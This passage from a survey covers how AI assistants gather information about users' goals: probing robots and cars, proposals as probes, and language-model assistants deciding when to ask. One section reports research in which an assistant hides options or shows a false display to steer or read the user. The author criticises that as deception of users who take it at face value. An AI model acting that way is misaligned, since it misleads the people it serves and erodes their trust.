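Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with assistants that learned by imitation, using a more realistic simulated user. One learned to predict what a user would build next and acted when it was confident, much like an autocomplete program. The other received further training on recordings of a human expert helping other players. Working alone, the simulated user needed 245 building actions, compared with about 240 with either imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero. The expert recordings covered only nine games, so an assistant trained on more of them might have done better.

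Finally, they tested the assistants with 16 people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the expert-trained imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert who couldn't see the plan. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

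The study shows that a learned planner can help real people when the number of possible goals is very large. It can't show how much of the benefit came from valuing information, because none of the assistants the planner was compared with combined the same goal predictions with Q_MDP. That comparison would be especially useful because users reveal the design as they build, and Q_MDP often does well in such cases.

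## Actions that reveal the goal without a question

AssistanceZero learns from whatever the user builds next. Other assistants look for evidence more actively. They choose an action that puts the user in a situation where people with different goals would respond differently, and then observe the response.

An action that reveals the goal could help Javdani and colleagues' robot arm when it is stuck midway between two cups. Suppose one cup is red and the other blue, the user is equally likely to want either, and the robot starts moving slowly towards the red one. Suppose also that 80% of users who want the blue cup push back, and 5% of those who want the red cup do so by accident. If the user pushes back, the probability of blue rises from 0.50 to 0.94. If the user does nothing, the probability of red rises from 0.50 to 0.83, because most users who want the blue cup would have pushed back.

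A robot that follows this evidence picks up the correct cup 87.5% of the time instead of 50%. If picking up the wrong cup loses 10 points, the probe is worth 3.75 points, before subtracting a penalty for the time it takes. Q_MDP does not count this benefit, so a robot using it stays where it is.

The user model determines which actions can work as probes. It must give the probability of a user response a_H given the state s, the assistant's action a_R, and the goal θ, written P(a_H | s, a_R, θ). An action can change the assistant's belief about the goal only if some response has different probabilities under two goals the assistant still considers possible. Lifting the hand straight up can't change the belief, because users would react the same way whichever cup they wanted.

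The user also has to notice the probe. Suppose only half of users see the hand moving and the rest do nothing. A push is as informative as before, but doing nothing now raises the probability of red only to 0.62. A robot that assumed everyone noticed would still put it at 0.83. *In the driver's mind* (2024) studied drivers in a simulator who were deciding whether to overtake while an automated car approached in the opposite lane and changed its speed to influence them. It found no evidence that they responded, even when the car braked hard for two seconds. They may not have perceived the change at that distance, or the simulator's picture may have been too coarse to show it.

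### A car that tests another driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed an autonomous car that probes other drivers. The hidden variable is whether the driver of a nearby car is attentive or distracted, though the same method could estimate a user's goal. The car plans a few steps ahead and chooses the moves with the highest expected total of

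H(b) − H(b′) + λ · r_goal.

Here b and b′ are the car's beliefs before and after it sees the driver's reaction, so the first two terms are the information gain. The last term, r_goal, is the reward for driving well, including avoiding collisions. The constant λ sets how much driving well counts relative to learning, and Sadigh and colleagues chose it by experiment.

The car needs a model of how each type of driver would react. Sadigh and colleagues built it as follows.

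1. They recorded people driving in a simulator and inferred a reward function from the recordings. It covers staying on the road, keeping to the lane, making progress and avoiding other cars.
2. They lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver.
3. To predict a reaction, the car assumes that the driver knows its next few moves and responds in the way that is best under the driver's own reward function.
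4. When the real reaction arrives, the car treats responses with lower reward as exponentially less likely, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

In each of three situations, the car found a way to test whether the other driver was paying attention, though nobody had programmed specific tests. On a highway, it edged into the other driver's lane. It braked slightly when the driver was behind it. At an intersection, it inched forward. An attentive driver would react to each of these moves, and a distracted one might not. A passive version of the car only avoided collisions and learned from whatever it saw.

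Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove with both versions of the car, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. On average, the cars estimated the probability that the driver was attentive at 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. These averages combine the active and passive cars, so they don't measure the benefit of probing. In a separate comparison, the active car's estimates were significantly more accurate than the passive car's, both when drivers were attentive and when they were distracted.

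The study was small, and the task was easier than real traffic because the car had to distinguish only two states, which the participants were told to act out. The study also measured how accurate the car's belief was, not whether the car drove better. Sadigh and colleagues say they don't claim to solve the full planning problem better. Their objective has the same weakness as other bonuses for reducing entropy, since the car may test a driver whose attention doesn't affect its route.

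Probing a driver also carries different risks from asking a question. Asking "Oregon or Maine?" loses one point whichever city the user wants. Edging into a lane is nearly harmless if the driver is attentive but dangerous if the driver is distracted, and the car edges in before it has determined which. In the study, the car moved back into its own lane or backed away from the intersection when the driver seemed distracted. But suppose one driver in ten is distracted and a probe causes a collision with one distracted driver in 10,000. That is one collision for every 100,000 probes, so a large fleet would cause collisions regularly even though a single car might never cause one.

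### Probing people who have not agreed to it

Unlike the participants in the simulator, drivers on a real highway haven't volunteered for a study, and they can't tell that the car in front braked to test them. They also can't decline the test the way a user can ignore a travel assistant's question, because they have to respond to a braking car or risk hitting it.

The other driver isn't the car's user and, unlike the user in an assistance game, doesn't share its reward. Sadigh and colleagues' car uses the driver's reward function only to predict what the driver will do. Alarming or delaying the driver doesn't lower the car's reward unless the designer includes those effects in r_goal.

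Drivers already probe one another. Sadigh and colleagues begin with a human driver who edges towards the next lane to see whether someone will make room. The driver being tested may benefit too, since a car that detects they are distracted can keep its distance.

This defence is more convincing for some probes than for others. Inching forward at an intersection shows other drivers what the car is trying to do and moves it towards its destination, while braking in front of someone just to see how they react does neither. A designer could restrict the car to probes that are also normal steps towards its destination, and penalise them for the trouble they cause others. This would keep the burden close to what drivers already accept from each other, although they still wouldn't have consented to it.

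Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept being probed. They also warn that a defensive driver might respond more aggressively, so the probe would change the behaviour it was meant to measure. Later work has not settled either point. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that probing improved results over passive learning, but only in simulation and with drivers who never adapted to the car. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a similar concern about the person inside the car. A vehicle that asks questions, explains its manoeuvres and prepares the driver to take over also changes the behaviour it uses to judge the driver's attention, so earlier findings about attention may not apply to such a vehicle.

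A robot can sometimes make the user's behaviour more informative without working against them. People with severe motor impairments often steer a robot arm with a simple device that controls only one or two directions at a time, and have to switch modes to control the others. If two cups stand side by side, the user's first movement in the left–right mode shows which one they want, whereas movements in the up–down mode look the same for both. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, developed a robot that selects the mode in which the user's own movements will best distinguish between the possible goals. In a pilot study with eight people, its choice of mode significantly reduced button presses, and helped more when the device was more limited or the task more complex.

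### Assistants that learned to seek information

Sadigh and colleagues rewarded their car directly for gaining information. Woodward and colleagues showed that an assistant can learn to seek information without such a reward. They trained two neural networks together in small grid worlds containing two kinds of object. One network, the principal, knew which kind to collect, and the other, the assistant, didn't. Both gained a point whenever either collected the right kind and lost a point whenever either collected the wrong kind. The networks could communicate only by moving.

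In the first experiment, the pair earned 4.6 points per game, compared with 4.0 for a principal working alone and 4.9 when the assistant also knew what to collect. When there was a 0.4-point penalty for each move by the principal, the principal left almost all the work to the assistant, which could learn what to collect even from the principal staying still.

The assistant began to seek information when Woodward and colleagues restricted what the networks could see. When it could see only the neighbouring squares, the assistant walked beside the principal until the principal did something that revealed the target, then went off to collect objects by itself.

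In another experiment, the assistant already knew the target half of the time, so the principal had no reason to volunteer the information. When the assistant network didn't know the target, it learned to ask by moving into the principal's view. The principal network learned to answer by approaching the object until the object came into view, then taking one more step only if the assistant should collect it.

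Ten people then took the principal's place. They scored 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone. The assistant and its original partner had scored 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. Without those games, people and the assistant did as well together as the trained pairs, so the loss came from misreading people rather than from poor teamwork. The networks had adapted too closely to each other. In the second experiment, for instance, each trained pair always started by moving in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs.

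This work is now mainly of historical interest. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained an assistant for a far larger set of goals. Their simulated user imitated human players instead of learning alongside the assistant, which leaves less room for the two to develop a private code. Assistants built on language models can ask in ordinary words, so they don't need to invent a signal, but they still have to decide when to ask.

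### Proposals as probes

Many assistants work by making proposals, such as an edit to a program, a draft letter or an itinerary. The user's response is evidence about their goal, and if they accept, some of the work is also done. De Peuter and Kaski's planner used both acceptances and rejections as evidence. A rejection is ambiguous, however, because the user may dislike the proposal or lack the time or patience to check it.

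Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include the effort of checking in the user model:

P(accept) = σ(κ [ΔV − ρ g(d)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

ΔV is how much better the proposal is for the user than what they have now. The distance d measures the size of the change, and g(d) converts it into the effort needed to check it. Zhu and colleagues mostly use d², so a change that is twice as big takes four times the effort to check. ρ is how strongly effort deters the user, and κ is how consistently they respond to the balance of gain and effort. The assistant is uncertain about ρ, κ and the goal, and it updates its belief about all three after each of the user's responses.

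Suppose an assistant proposes a large rewrite of a program, with d = 3, ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The rewrite is worth 4 to a user with goal A and −3 to a user with goal B, and the two goals are equally likely. Even a user with goal A rejects the rewrite 62% of the time, because it takes so long to check. A rejection therefore lowers the probability of goal A only from 0.50 to 0.38. An assistant that ignored the effort of checking would expect a user with goal A to accept 98% of the time, so a single rejection would lower the probability to 0.02. It would then stop offering the change even to a user who wants it and might have accepted a smaller version.

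To avoid this mistake, the assistant has to learn how much effort the user will tolerate. The next table shows how users with different values of ρ would respond to proposals of increasing size. It assumes that κ = 1 and that the gain equals the size of the change.

| Size of the change | Chance of acceptance if ρ = 0.3 | Chance of acceptance if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 57% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
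| 3 | 57% | 4% |
| 5 | 8% | under 1% |

A change of size 3 best distinguishes the two users, but if both types are equally common, the assistant should expect a rejection about 70% of the time. Both users often accept small changes, and both reject very large ones, so changes of either size reveal little. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that if effort grows faster than gain, the response is most informative about ρ at a size that the user is more likely to reject than accept. An assistant that always offers whatever is most likely to be accepted will therefore miss useful evidence. However, the result concerns learning about effort, not about the goal, and Zhu and colleagues don't recommend seeking rejections for their own sake.

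Their planner, PROSE-PLAN, looks two proposals ahead and works out how each possible response would change its belief. They tested it with simulated users in two tasks. In the first, a path splits into four branches, and the user wants to reach the end of one of them. The assistant can make five proposals, each naming a position on the map, and the user either moves there or stays put. The second task has two destinations, and the assistant can make only two proposals. The table shows how often the user reached the preferred destination when proposals took a lot of effort to check.

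| Planner | Four branches, five proposals | Two destinations, two proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one proposal ahead | 21.5% | 55.0% |
| Looks two ahead but ignores what the first response would teach it | 76.5% | 55.5% |
| PROSE-PLAN | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Looks two ahead and already knows the user's parameters | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The second task shows the benefit of planning to gather information. Either destination is worth at least 4 points to the user, but a planner that proposes one immediately learns little from the response about which they prefer. A halfway point is worth less, but users mostly accept it only if it lies on the way to their preferred destination. PROSE-PLAN proposed a halfway point first every time, and the two planners above it in the table never did. The gain in value was small, from 4.54 to 4.73 points, because the wrong destination was worth nearly as much as the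 right one.

In the first task, a planner that ignored the value of information but still updated its belief after each real response did 25 percentage points better than PROSE-PLAN. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary proposals in this task already reveal the user's preferred branch, so anticipating the evidence is partly redundant. But redundancy alone would make the two planners perform about equally, so it doesn't explain the gap. Looking two proposals ahead is a crude approximation when there are five, and making one part of such a plan more accurate may not improve the plan as a whole.

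PROSE-PLAN also had no advantage over simpler planners when proposals were easier to check. The simulated users followed the same equation the planner assumed, so these results show what planning can gain from a correct model of effort, but they don't test whether the model describes people.

### Hiding information from the user

An assistant's action can also affect what the user learns about the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. An action interferes with the user's observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the user more information. An assistant that shares the user's goal may still choose such an action.

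Giving the user more information is often the right choice for an assistant. In one example, an assistant installs software with a 50% chance of success, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a report on the installation, the user should not run the experiment and earns 0. If the assistant turns on error messages, the user runs it only after a success and earns 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant turns them on. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with what the user observes if it has no information that the user lacks and the user responds optimally.

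The result changes when the assistant knows something that it can't tell the user. Suppose a user chooses from a list of eight versions of a program, and only the assistant can see that just two are compatible with the user's other software. A user choosing at random from the full list succeeds 25% of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, the user always succeeds. In this game, every optimal pair of policies requires the assistant to hide something.

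If the user knows the assistant's rule, the shorter list also shows which versions are compatible, and the full list doesn't. The user can therefore do better with the shorter list without contradicting Good's theorem. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference when they judge the assistant's whole policy in this way instead of each action alone. The assistant also has no need to hide anything if it can tell the user what it knows. Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

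Filtering can also hide evidence about the user. If only one version remains on the list, every user picks it regardless of their other preferences, so the assistant learns nothing from the choice.

A second reason for interference is to find out what the user wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics processors, and doesn't know which the user would prefer. It can make one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and see which the user picks. This is the assistant's best response if the user always chooses the option that looks better. The incentive disappears if the user can communicate their preferences to the assistant.

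Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant could ask, but say that asking before every decision would be cumbersome. That is a weak argument for the false display, because a single honest question about graphics machines would reveal the same preference, and the assistant could reuse the answer just as often. The model also leaves out the trust that the assistant would lose if the user discovered the trick. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, but that doesn't protect a user who takes the display at face value.

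The third reason is that users make mistakes. Suppose that one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A full manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, which the user then expects to be worth 4 points. In the model, users are more likely to choose correctly when they expect a larger difference in value between the settings. With the summary, they choose correctly 98% of the time. With the manual, they do so 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1 point and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7. The summary yields 3.93 points on average and the manual 3.86, so the assistant should offer the summary.

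Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products. The user could see one feature of each product, and the assistant could see a different feature of some of them. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, in effect making the choice itself. When the user chose more carefully, hiding too many products kept the user from applying what they knew. Hiding products only did harm when the assistant had no knowledge of its own.

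They suggest that future assistants could disclose their interference and let users override it. A filtered list becomes more informative once the user knows the rule behind it, and a summary works just as well if the user knows that a manual exists. The false choice between computers may stop working, because a user who knows the display is false has less reason to choose according to it.

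## Language-model assistants that decide when to ask

An assistant built on a language model can ask in ordinary words what the user wants, so it has less need for probes and signals. It still has to work out whether a question is worth asking, which is harder than in the Portland task, where the designer listed two goals, one question and two replies, and supplied the probability of mishearing. A user who types "plan a birthday dinner for my mother" could have any of countless goals in mind. The assistant could ask about the budget, the guests or the food, and the user could reply with any sentence.

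Nobody can list every goal in advance, so the assistant can't keep a probability for each one. It also can't reliably apply Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of a reply under each goal. A language model can in principle supply these probabilities, since it assigns one to any text, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that they often depend on features unrelated to meaning, such as typos and text length. They add that existing solvers for POMDPs and assistance games, such as SARSOP, POMCP and AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and conversations in natural language.

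### Training a model to ask

One way around these problems is to skip the calculation and train a model to ask good questions. STaR-GATE (2024) and CollabLLM (2025) fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) to ask questions that lead to better responses later in the conversation. The fine-tuned model writes its next message, which may or may not be a question, so the user doesn't wait for any extra computation.

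Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that such methods usually assume a fixed burden for each question. Some of them, including STaR-GATE, also assume the conversation ends once the assistant answers, so they don't account for corrections. Dong and colleagues add that such training is often task-specific and needs a carefully designed simulation. A travel company that wanted its assistant to ask business travellers fewer questions might have to retrain the model. Both groups instead leave the model unchanged and calculate the value of a question during the conversation.

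### How REVOIR weighs a question

The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues developed, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), uses a language model for every part of the calculation. In their question-answering experiment, it goes through these steps on each turn:

1. It writes five different interpretations of the user's request. On later turns, it can keep, drop or replace them.
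2. It rates how well each interpretation fits the conversation so far, from 0 to 10, and divides each rating by the total. These weights are its belief.
3. It drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would serve a user with each interpretation. The weighted average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the value of answering now.
4. It writes five possible questions. For each one, it simulates a user with each interpretation in turn, writes the reply that user would give, updates the weights, and drafts and rates a new answer. The average rating, minus a penalty for long messages, is the value of asking that question.
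5. If the best question is worth more than answering, it asks that question. Otherwise it gives its answer.

Suppose a user asks, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" The 1947 film, the 1994 remake and the 1973 television version each had a different actor. For illustration, suppose REVOIR writes only these three interpretations and rates them 10, 6 and 4, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An answer that names only Edmund Gwenn, the actor in the 1947 film, is right only under the first interpretation, so it is worth 0.5. Asking which version the user means is worth 1, because every simulated reply leads to the right actor and short messages carry no penalty, so REVOIR asks.

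The weights only roughly approximate probabilities. If the model rates one interpretation at 10 and four others at 1 each, the first gets a weight of 0.71, however strong the evidence for it. The model also rates the interpretations afresh after each reply, so the average of its possible new beliefs can differ from its current belief, whereas Bayes' rule requires them to be equal.

Good's theorem also assumes that the assistant can choose from the same actions before and after the reply. REVOIR drafts a new answer each time, and the new one could be worse than the old one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Suppose that rewards span a range of D, and that each draft has a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best possible answer. If REVOIR picks the best of K drafts, it falls short of the best answer by at most

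ε + (D − ε)δᴷ

on average. A question still helps, before its cost, if the information is worth more than this. With D = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 0.24 for one draft and about 0.06 for three. In the question-answering experiment, REVOIR wrote only one draft.

The calculation changes if the user can reply "No, I meant the remake", because a wrong answer then also leads to information. REVOIR values answering at

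V_act = Σ wₙ Gₙ + (1 − w_max) Σ wₙ (G′ₙ − cₙ), summed over the interpretations n.

Here wₙ is the weight of an interpretation, and Gₙ is the rating of the first answer under it. G′ₙ is the expected rating of a second answer, given after a user with that interpretation corrects the first, and cₙ is the penalty for writing the correction. REVOIR uses 1 − w_max, where w_max is the highest weight, as a rough estimate of the chance that the user will need to correct the first answer.

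In the film example, the value of answering rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as that of asking. REVOIR asks only if asking is worth strictly more, so it names Gwenn and lets the user correct it. This makes sense for film trivia, where a wrong answer wastes a few seconds. The general model can include a penalty for a wrong action, but in this experiment the penalties depended only on word count. The results therefore don't show how REVOIR behaves when a wrong guess does lasting harm.

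### Results on ambiguous questions

CondAmbigQA is a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings and a correct answer for each meaning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 380 pairs of a question and one of its meanings. The language model GPT-4o-mini played a user who intended that meaning and scored the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the conversation ended when the assistant answered, and in the other, the simulated user could correct the assistant up to five times.

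They compared REVOIR with several other methods. ReAct is a common way of building assistants in which a model writes out its reasoning before choosing what to do. REIGN is a copy of REVOIR that maximises information gain instead of reward. Another assistant asks questions until its entropy falls below a fixed level, and another is fine-tuned with Reflection-DPO. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model they tested, with the tightest word limits for REVOIR and REIGN.

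| Method | Questions, no corrections | Score, no corrections | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Fixed entropy level | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| REIGN | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
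| Fine-tuned (Reflection-DPO) | 3.28 | 0.451 | 4.14 | 0.83 | 0.493 |

The scores are close together. Even an assistant that knew the correct answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619. ReAct scored slightly higher than REVOIR in both versions, but it asked about twice as many questions in one and more than four times as many in the other. To combine the two measures, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for every question or correction and compared each method at its best setting. REVOIR did best whenever the penalty was above 0.008 points without corrections, or above 0.002 with them, so a designer would prefer another method only if they gave the user's time almost no weight.

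REVOIR's advantage was clearer with larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it scored higher than every version of ReAct when the user couldn't correct the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and the fixed entropy level came close to REVOIR's score but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

The fine-tuned model did worse than one that never asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect this happened because its training rewarded questions for making the wording of a reference answer more probable, not for leading to a better answer. They had adapted the method from another task and had little training data, so the result is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

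When the simulated user could make corrections, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that it also needed less clarification overall, counting questions and corrections together, which was true at six of the seven word limits they tried. The total rose from 1.94 to 2.24 at the tightest limit, shown in the table, and fell from 5.57 to 3.85 at the loosest. REIGN's total rose at every limit, because corrections don't help an assistant that tries to reach certainty before it answers.

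Corrections help only if users notice mistakes. To check the simulation, people at the researchers' university read logged conversations with REVOIR and ReAct and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations but were more lenient, accepting 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Several of these 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning that the user was supposed to have in mind. A real user might accept such an answer and never learn that it was wrong, in which case asking first would have been better.

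The same people compared pairs of final answers. When they preferred one, their choice matched the automatic scores in 41 of 57 cases. But they only read conversations, and nobody in the study used the assistant.

### More reasoning and fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and found that it asked fewer questions when it reasoned for longer. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few, and its scores improved only slightly and irregularly. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models. They attribute this to the models using the extra reasoning to improve their answers without considering whether more information from the user would help.

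Asking fewer questions can be reasonable. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned more and answered directly, it scored higher than any assistant that asked questions. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. An answer like this is right under nearly every interpretation, so the assistant gains little by asking. The longer answer takes more time to read, but the scoring didn't penalise length. This approach doesn't work for booking a plane ticket, because the assistant can't book both cities and let the user ignore one.

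The explanation fits GPT-5.4-mini better, because ReAct scored lower than REVOIR with that model, which suggests that more questions would have helped. The reasoning models compared here (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) are the small models in their families, so the largest models may behave differently. The three also differed from one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions under any method, and almost none when the user could correct it, except under REIGN.

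### Household tasks with hidden preferences

The second experiment uses a benchmark called ADAPT, in which an assistant carries out cooking tasks in a simulated house with more than 230 objects. A simulated user might ask for an omelette without mentioning their preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished task satisfies.

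In its best version, REVOIR keeps a separate probability for each possible preference instead of weighing complete sets of preferences. To estimate the value of a question, REVOIR writes a full plan for each belief it might hold after the reply, predicts the final state of the kitchen under each plan, and estimates how many of the likely preferences that state would satisfy.

| Assistant | Users seen in the examples or training | New users | Questions per task |
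|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | 34.1% | 33.5% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR asked only two or so questions, even though the penalty for each was just 0.0005. At that penalty, a question was worth asking if it raised the expected score by more than 0.05 percentage points. STaR-GATE also asked two questions and did much worse, so the number of questions can't explain the difference in performance.

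The examples described other users' preferences, and REVOIR read them while updating its belief. Without them, it roughly matched the assistant that always asks. Its lead of about six points with the examples therefore probably comes largely from information about what people tend to prefer, and less from better decisions about when to ask. This is still encouraging for practical assistants, since a company with many customers could supply such examples without fine-tuning a model.

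Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the figures for the other assistants from the research that introduced ADAPT. Those assistants could ask questions at any point in the task, whereas REVOIR had to ask all of its questions before starting. This puts REVOIR at a disadvantage, because it can't begin the shared steps and ask about the rest later, as the pie-making robot did. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list both as limitations and say the next step is to evaluate REVOIR with real users.

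### Value of information with a fixed list of goals

Dong and colleagues stay closer to the textbook calculation by giving the assistant lists of possible goals and questions. They prompt a language model to estimate the probability of each goal and to predict the reply to each question under each goal. The model then estimates the goal probabilities again, assuming each reply in turn. The assistant asks the question with the greatest expected gain if that gain exceeds a fixed penalty. It can ask only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, to keep the number of possible replies small.

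They tested the value-of-information rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four simulated tasks. The assistant had to guess which of 100 animals a player had in mind, diagnose one of 15 diseases from the start of a real doctor-patient conversation, choose one of three flights for a user after seeing five of their earlier choices, or buy a product from an online shop after the researchers had removed details from the request. They compared the assistant with others that asked a fixed number of questions, stopped at a fixed confidence level, or decided for themselves whether to ask. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each condition.

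The next table shows how the penalty per question affected the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and disease tasks.

| Penalty per question | Best tuned alternative | Its total reward | Reward with the value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
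| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changes as the penalty rises, which supports Dong and colleagues' objection to fixed confidence levels. But at the two highest penalties, their rule does worse than the best alternative. In the last row, it does almost a point worse than never asking. An assistant with accurate estimates asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it can't do worse than one that never asks. The model most likely overestimated what it would learn from the answers.

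A check of the model's probabilities is consistent with this. Its confidence in an animal roughly matched how often it was right, but its confidence in a disease was less accurate. An assistant that overestimates the value of answers asks too many questions, and the resulting loss grows with the penalty for each question. Designers whose priority is to avoid bothering busy users should therefore test the estimates first.

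### Training on information gain

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, return to fine-tuning but reward the model for what each question reveals. They add a small second language model, the clarifier, to a customer-service assistant that uses software tools. Whenever the assistant uses a tool, the clarifier reads the result and decides whether to ask the user a question. For example, if a search for an order fails because a detail is missing, the clarifier can ask for that detail.

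After each question, training rewards the clarifier with

R = (1/L) [log P(g | conversation, question, reply) − log P(g | conversation)],

where g is a written description of the user's true goal and L is its length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. P is the probability that the clarifier assigns to that description. A reward of 0.15, the average that the clarifier reached after about 200 training steps, means that the reply makes each token of the goal about 16% more probable on average. If the clarifier doesn't ask, its reward is zero, and an irrelevant exchange can make the reward negative, so the clarifier learns when to stay silent.

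During training, the simulated user gives information only when asked specific, relevant questions. With a more forthcoming user, the clarifier could earn a high reward by asking a vague question such as "Can you tell me more?" and would never learn to ask about the missing detail.

Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on online shopping tasks. They tested it on 115 new shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They modified the benchmark to make the customer's first request vague. The table gives averages for five assistants.

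| Clarifier | Shopping tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 |
| Larger model without this training | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained clarifier | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

The trained clarifier asked fewer questions than the larger model and was the only one that helped. It was not trained on any airline tasks, so it seems to have learned something more general than which details a shop needs. The gains are small, however. Each of the 50 airline tasks is worth two percentage points, so the average gain there is fewer than three tasks per assistant.

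A better question can add little when the assistant has other problems. One of the five assistants, Qwen3-8B, completed 15.4% of tasks on average with the vague request and 17.8% with the trained clarifier. Even with the user's full goal given at the start, it completed only 18%. Most of its failures therefore had causes other than uncertainty about the goal.

In another test, Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions the clarifier could ask. The average success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. They explain this by saying that a long exchange distracts the assistant from the task. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a language model can't simply ignore an unhelpful answer. Irrelevant text anywhere in the conversation can change what the model does next.

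This training also needs the user's true goal as a reference. A benchmark supplies it, but a company would have to infer it from records of real conversations. Deng and colleagues suggest weaker forms of feedback as a topic for future research.

### Separating an unclear request from a difficult task

A language model can also report how unsure it is. But an assistant shopping for a shirt may report low confidence because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a size. Asking the user helps mainly in the second case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore has the assistant report two numbers before it acts. One is its confidence that the next action will help. The other, u, is its uncertainty about the request, from 0 for a fully specified goal to 1 for a goal with critical details missing. If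 u is 0.5 or more, the assistant must ask for clarification.

Telling an assistant to ask about any missing detail requires only a change to the prompt, so it works with any commercial model and adds no extra model calls. The rule includes no estimate of an answer's value, so an assistant that follows it will ask about a missing colour even if the shop sells only one.

Matsnev tested the method with five language models on simulated online shopping and household tasks, after removing important details from half of the requests. If the assistant asked for clarification on one of these, it received the complete original request, whatever its question. The test therefore measured whether the assistant noticed that something was missing, not whether it could ask a good question.

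The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the assistant's questions that concerned an incomplete request) and recall (the share of incomplete requests that it asked about). On household tasks, the method's average F1 score was 73% higher than for an assistant that reported a single confidence figure, and 36% higher than for one that also remembered its earlier figures. The method scored highest with all five models on the shopping tasks and with four of the five on the household tasks.

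These improvements look less impressive when compared with always asking. If half the requests are incomplete, an assistant that always asks has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.67. Matsnev's method averaged 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks. Needless questions reduce F1 less than they reduce accuracy, so accuracy is a useful second measure. The method classified 68% of household requests correctly but only 49% of shopping requests, compared with 50% for always asking.

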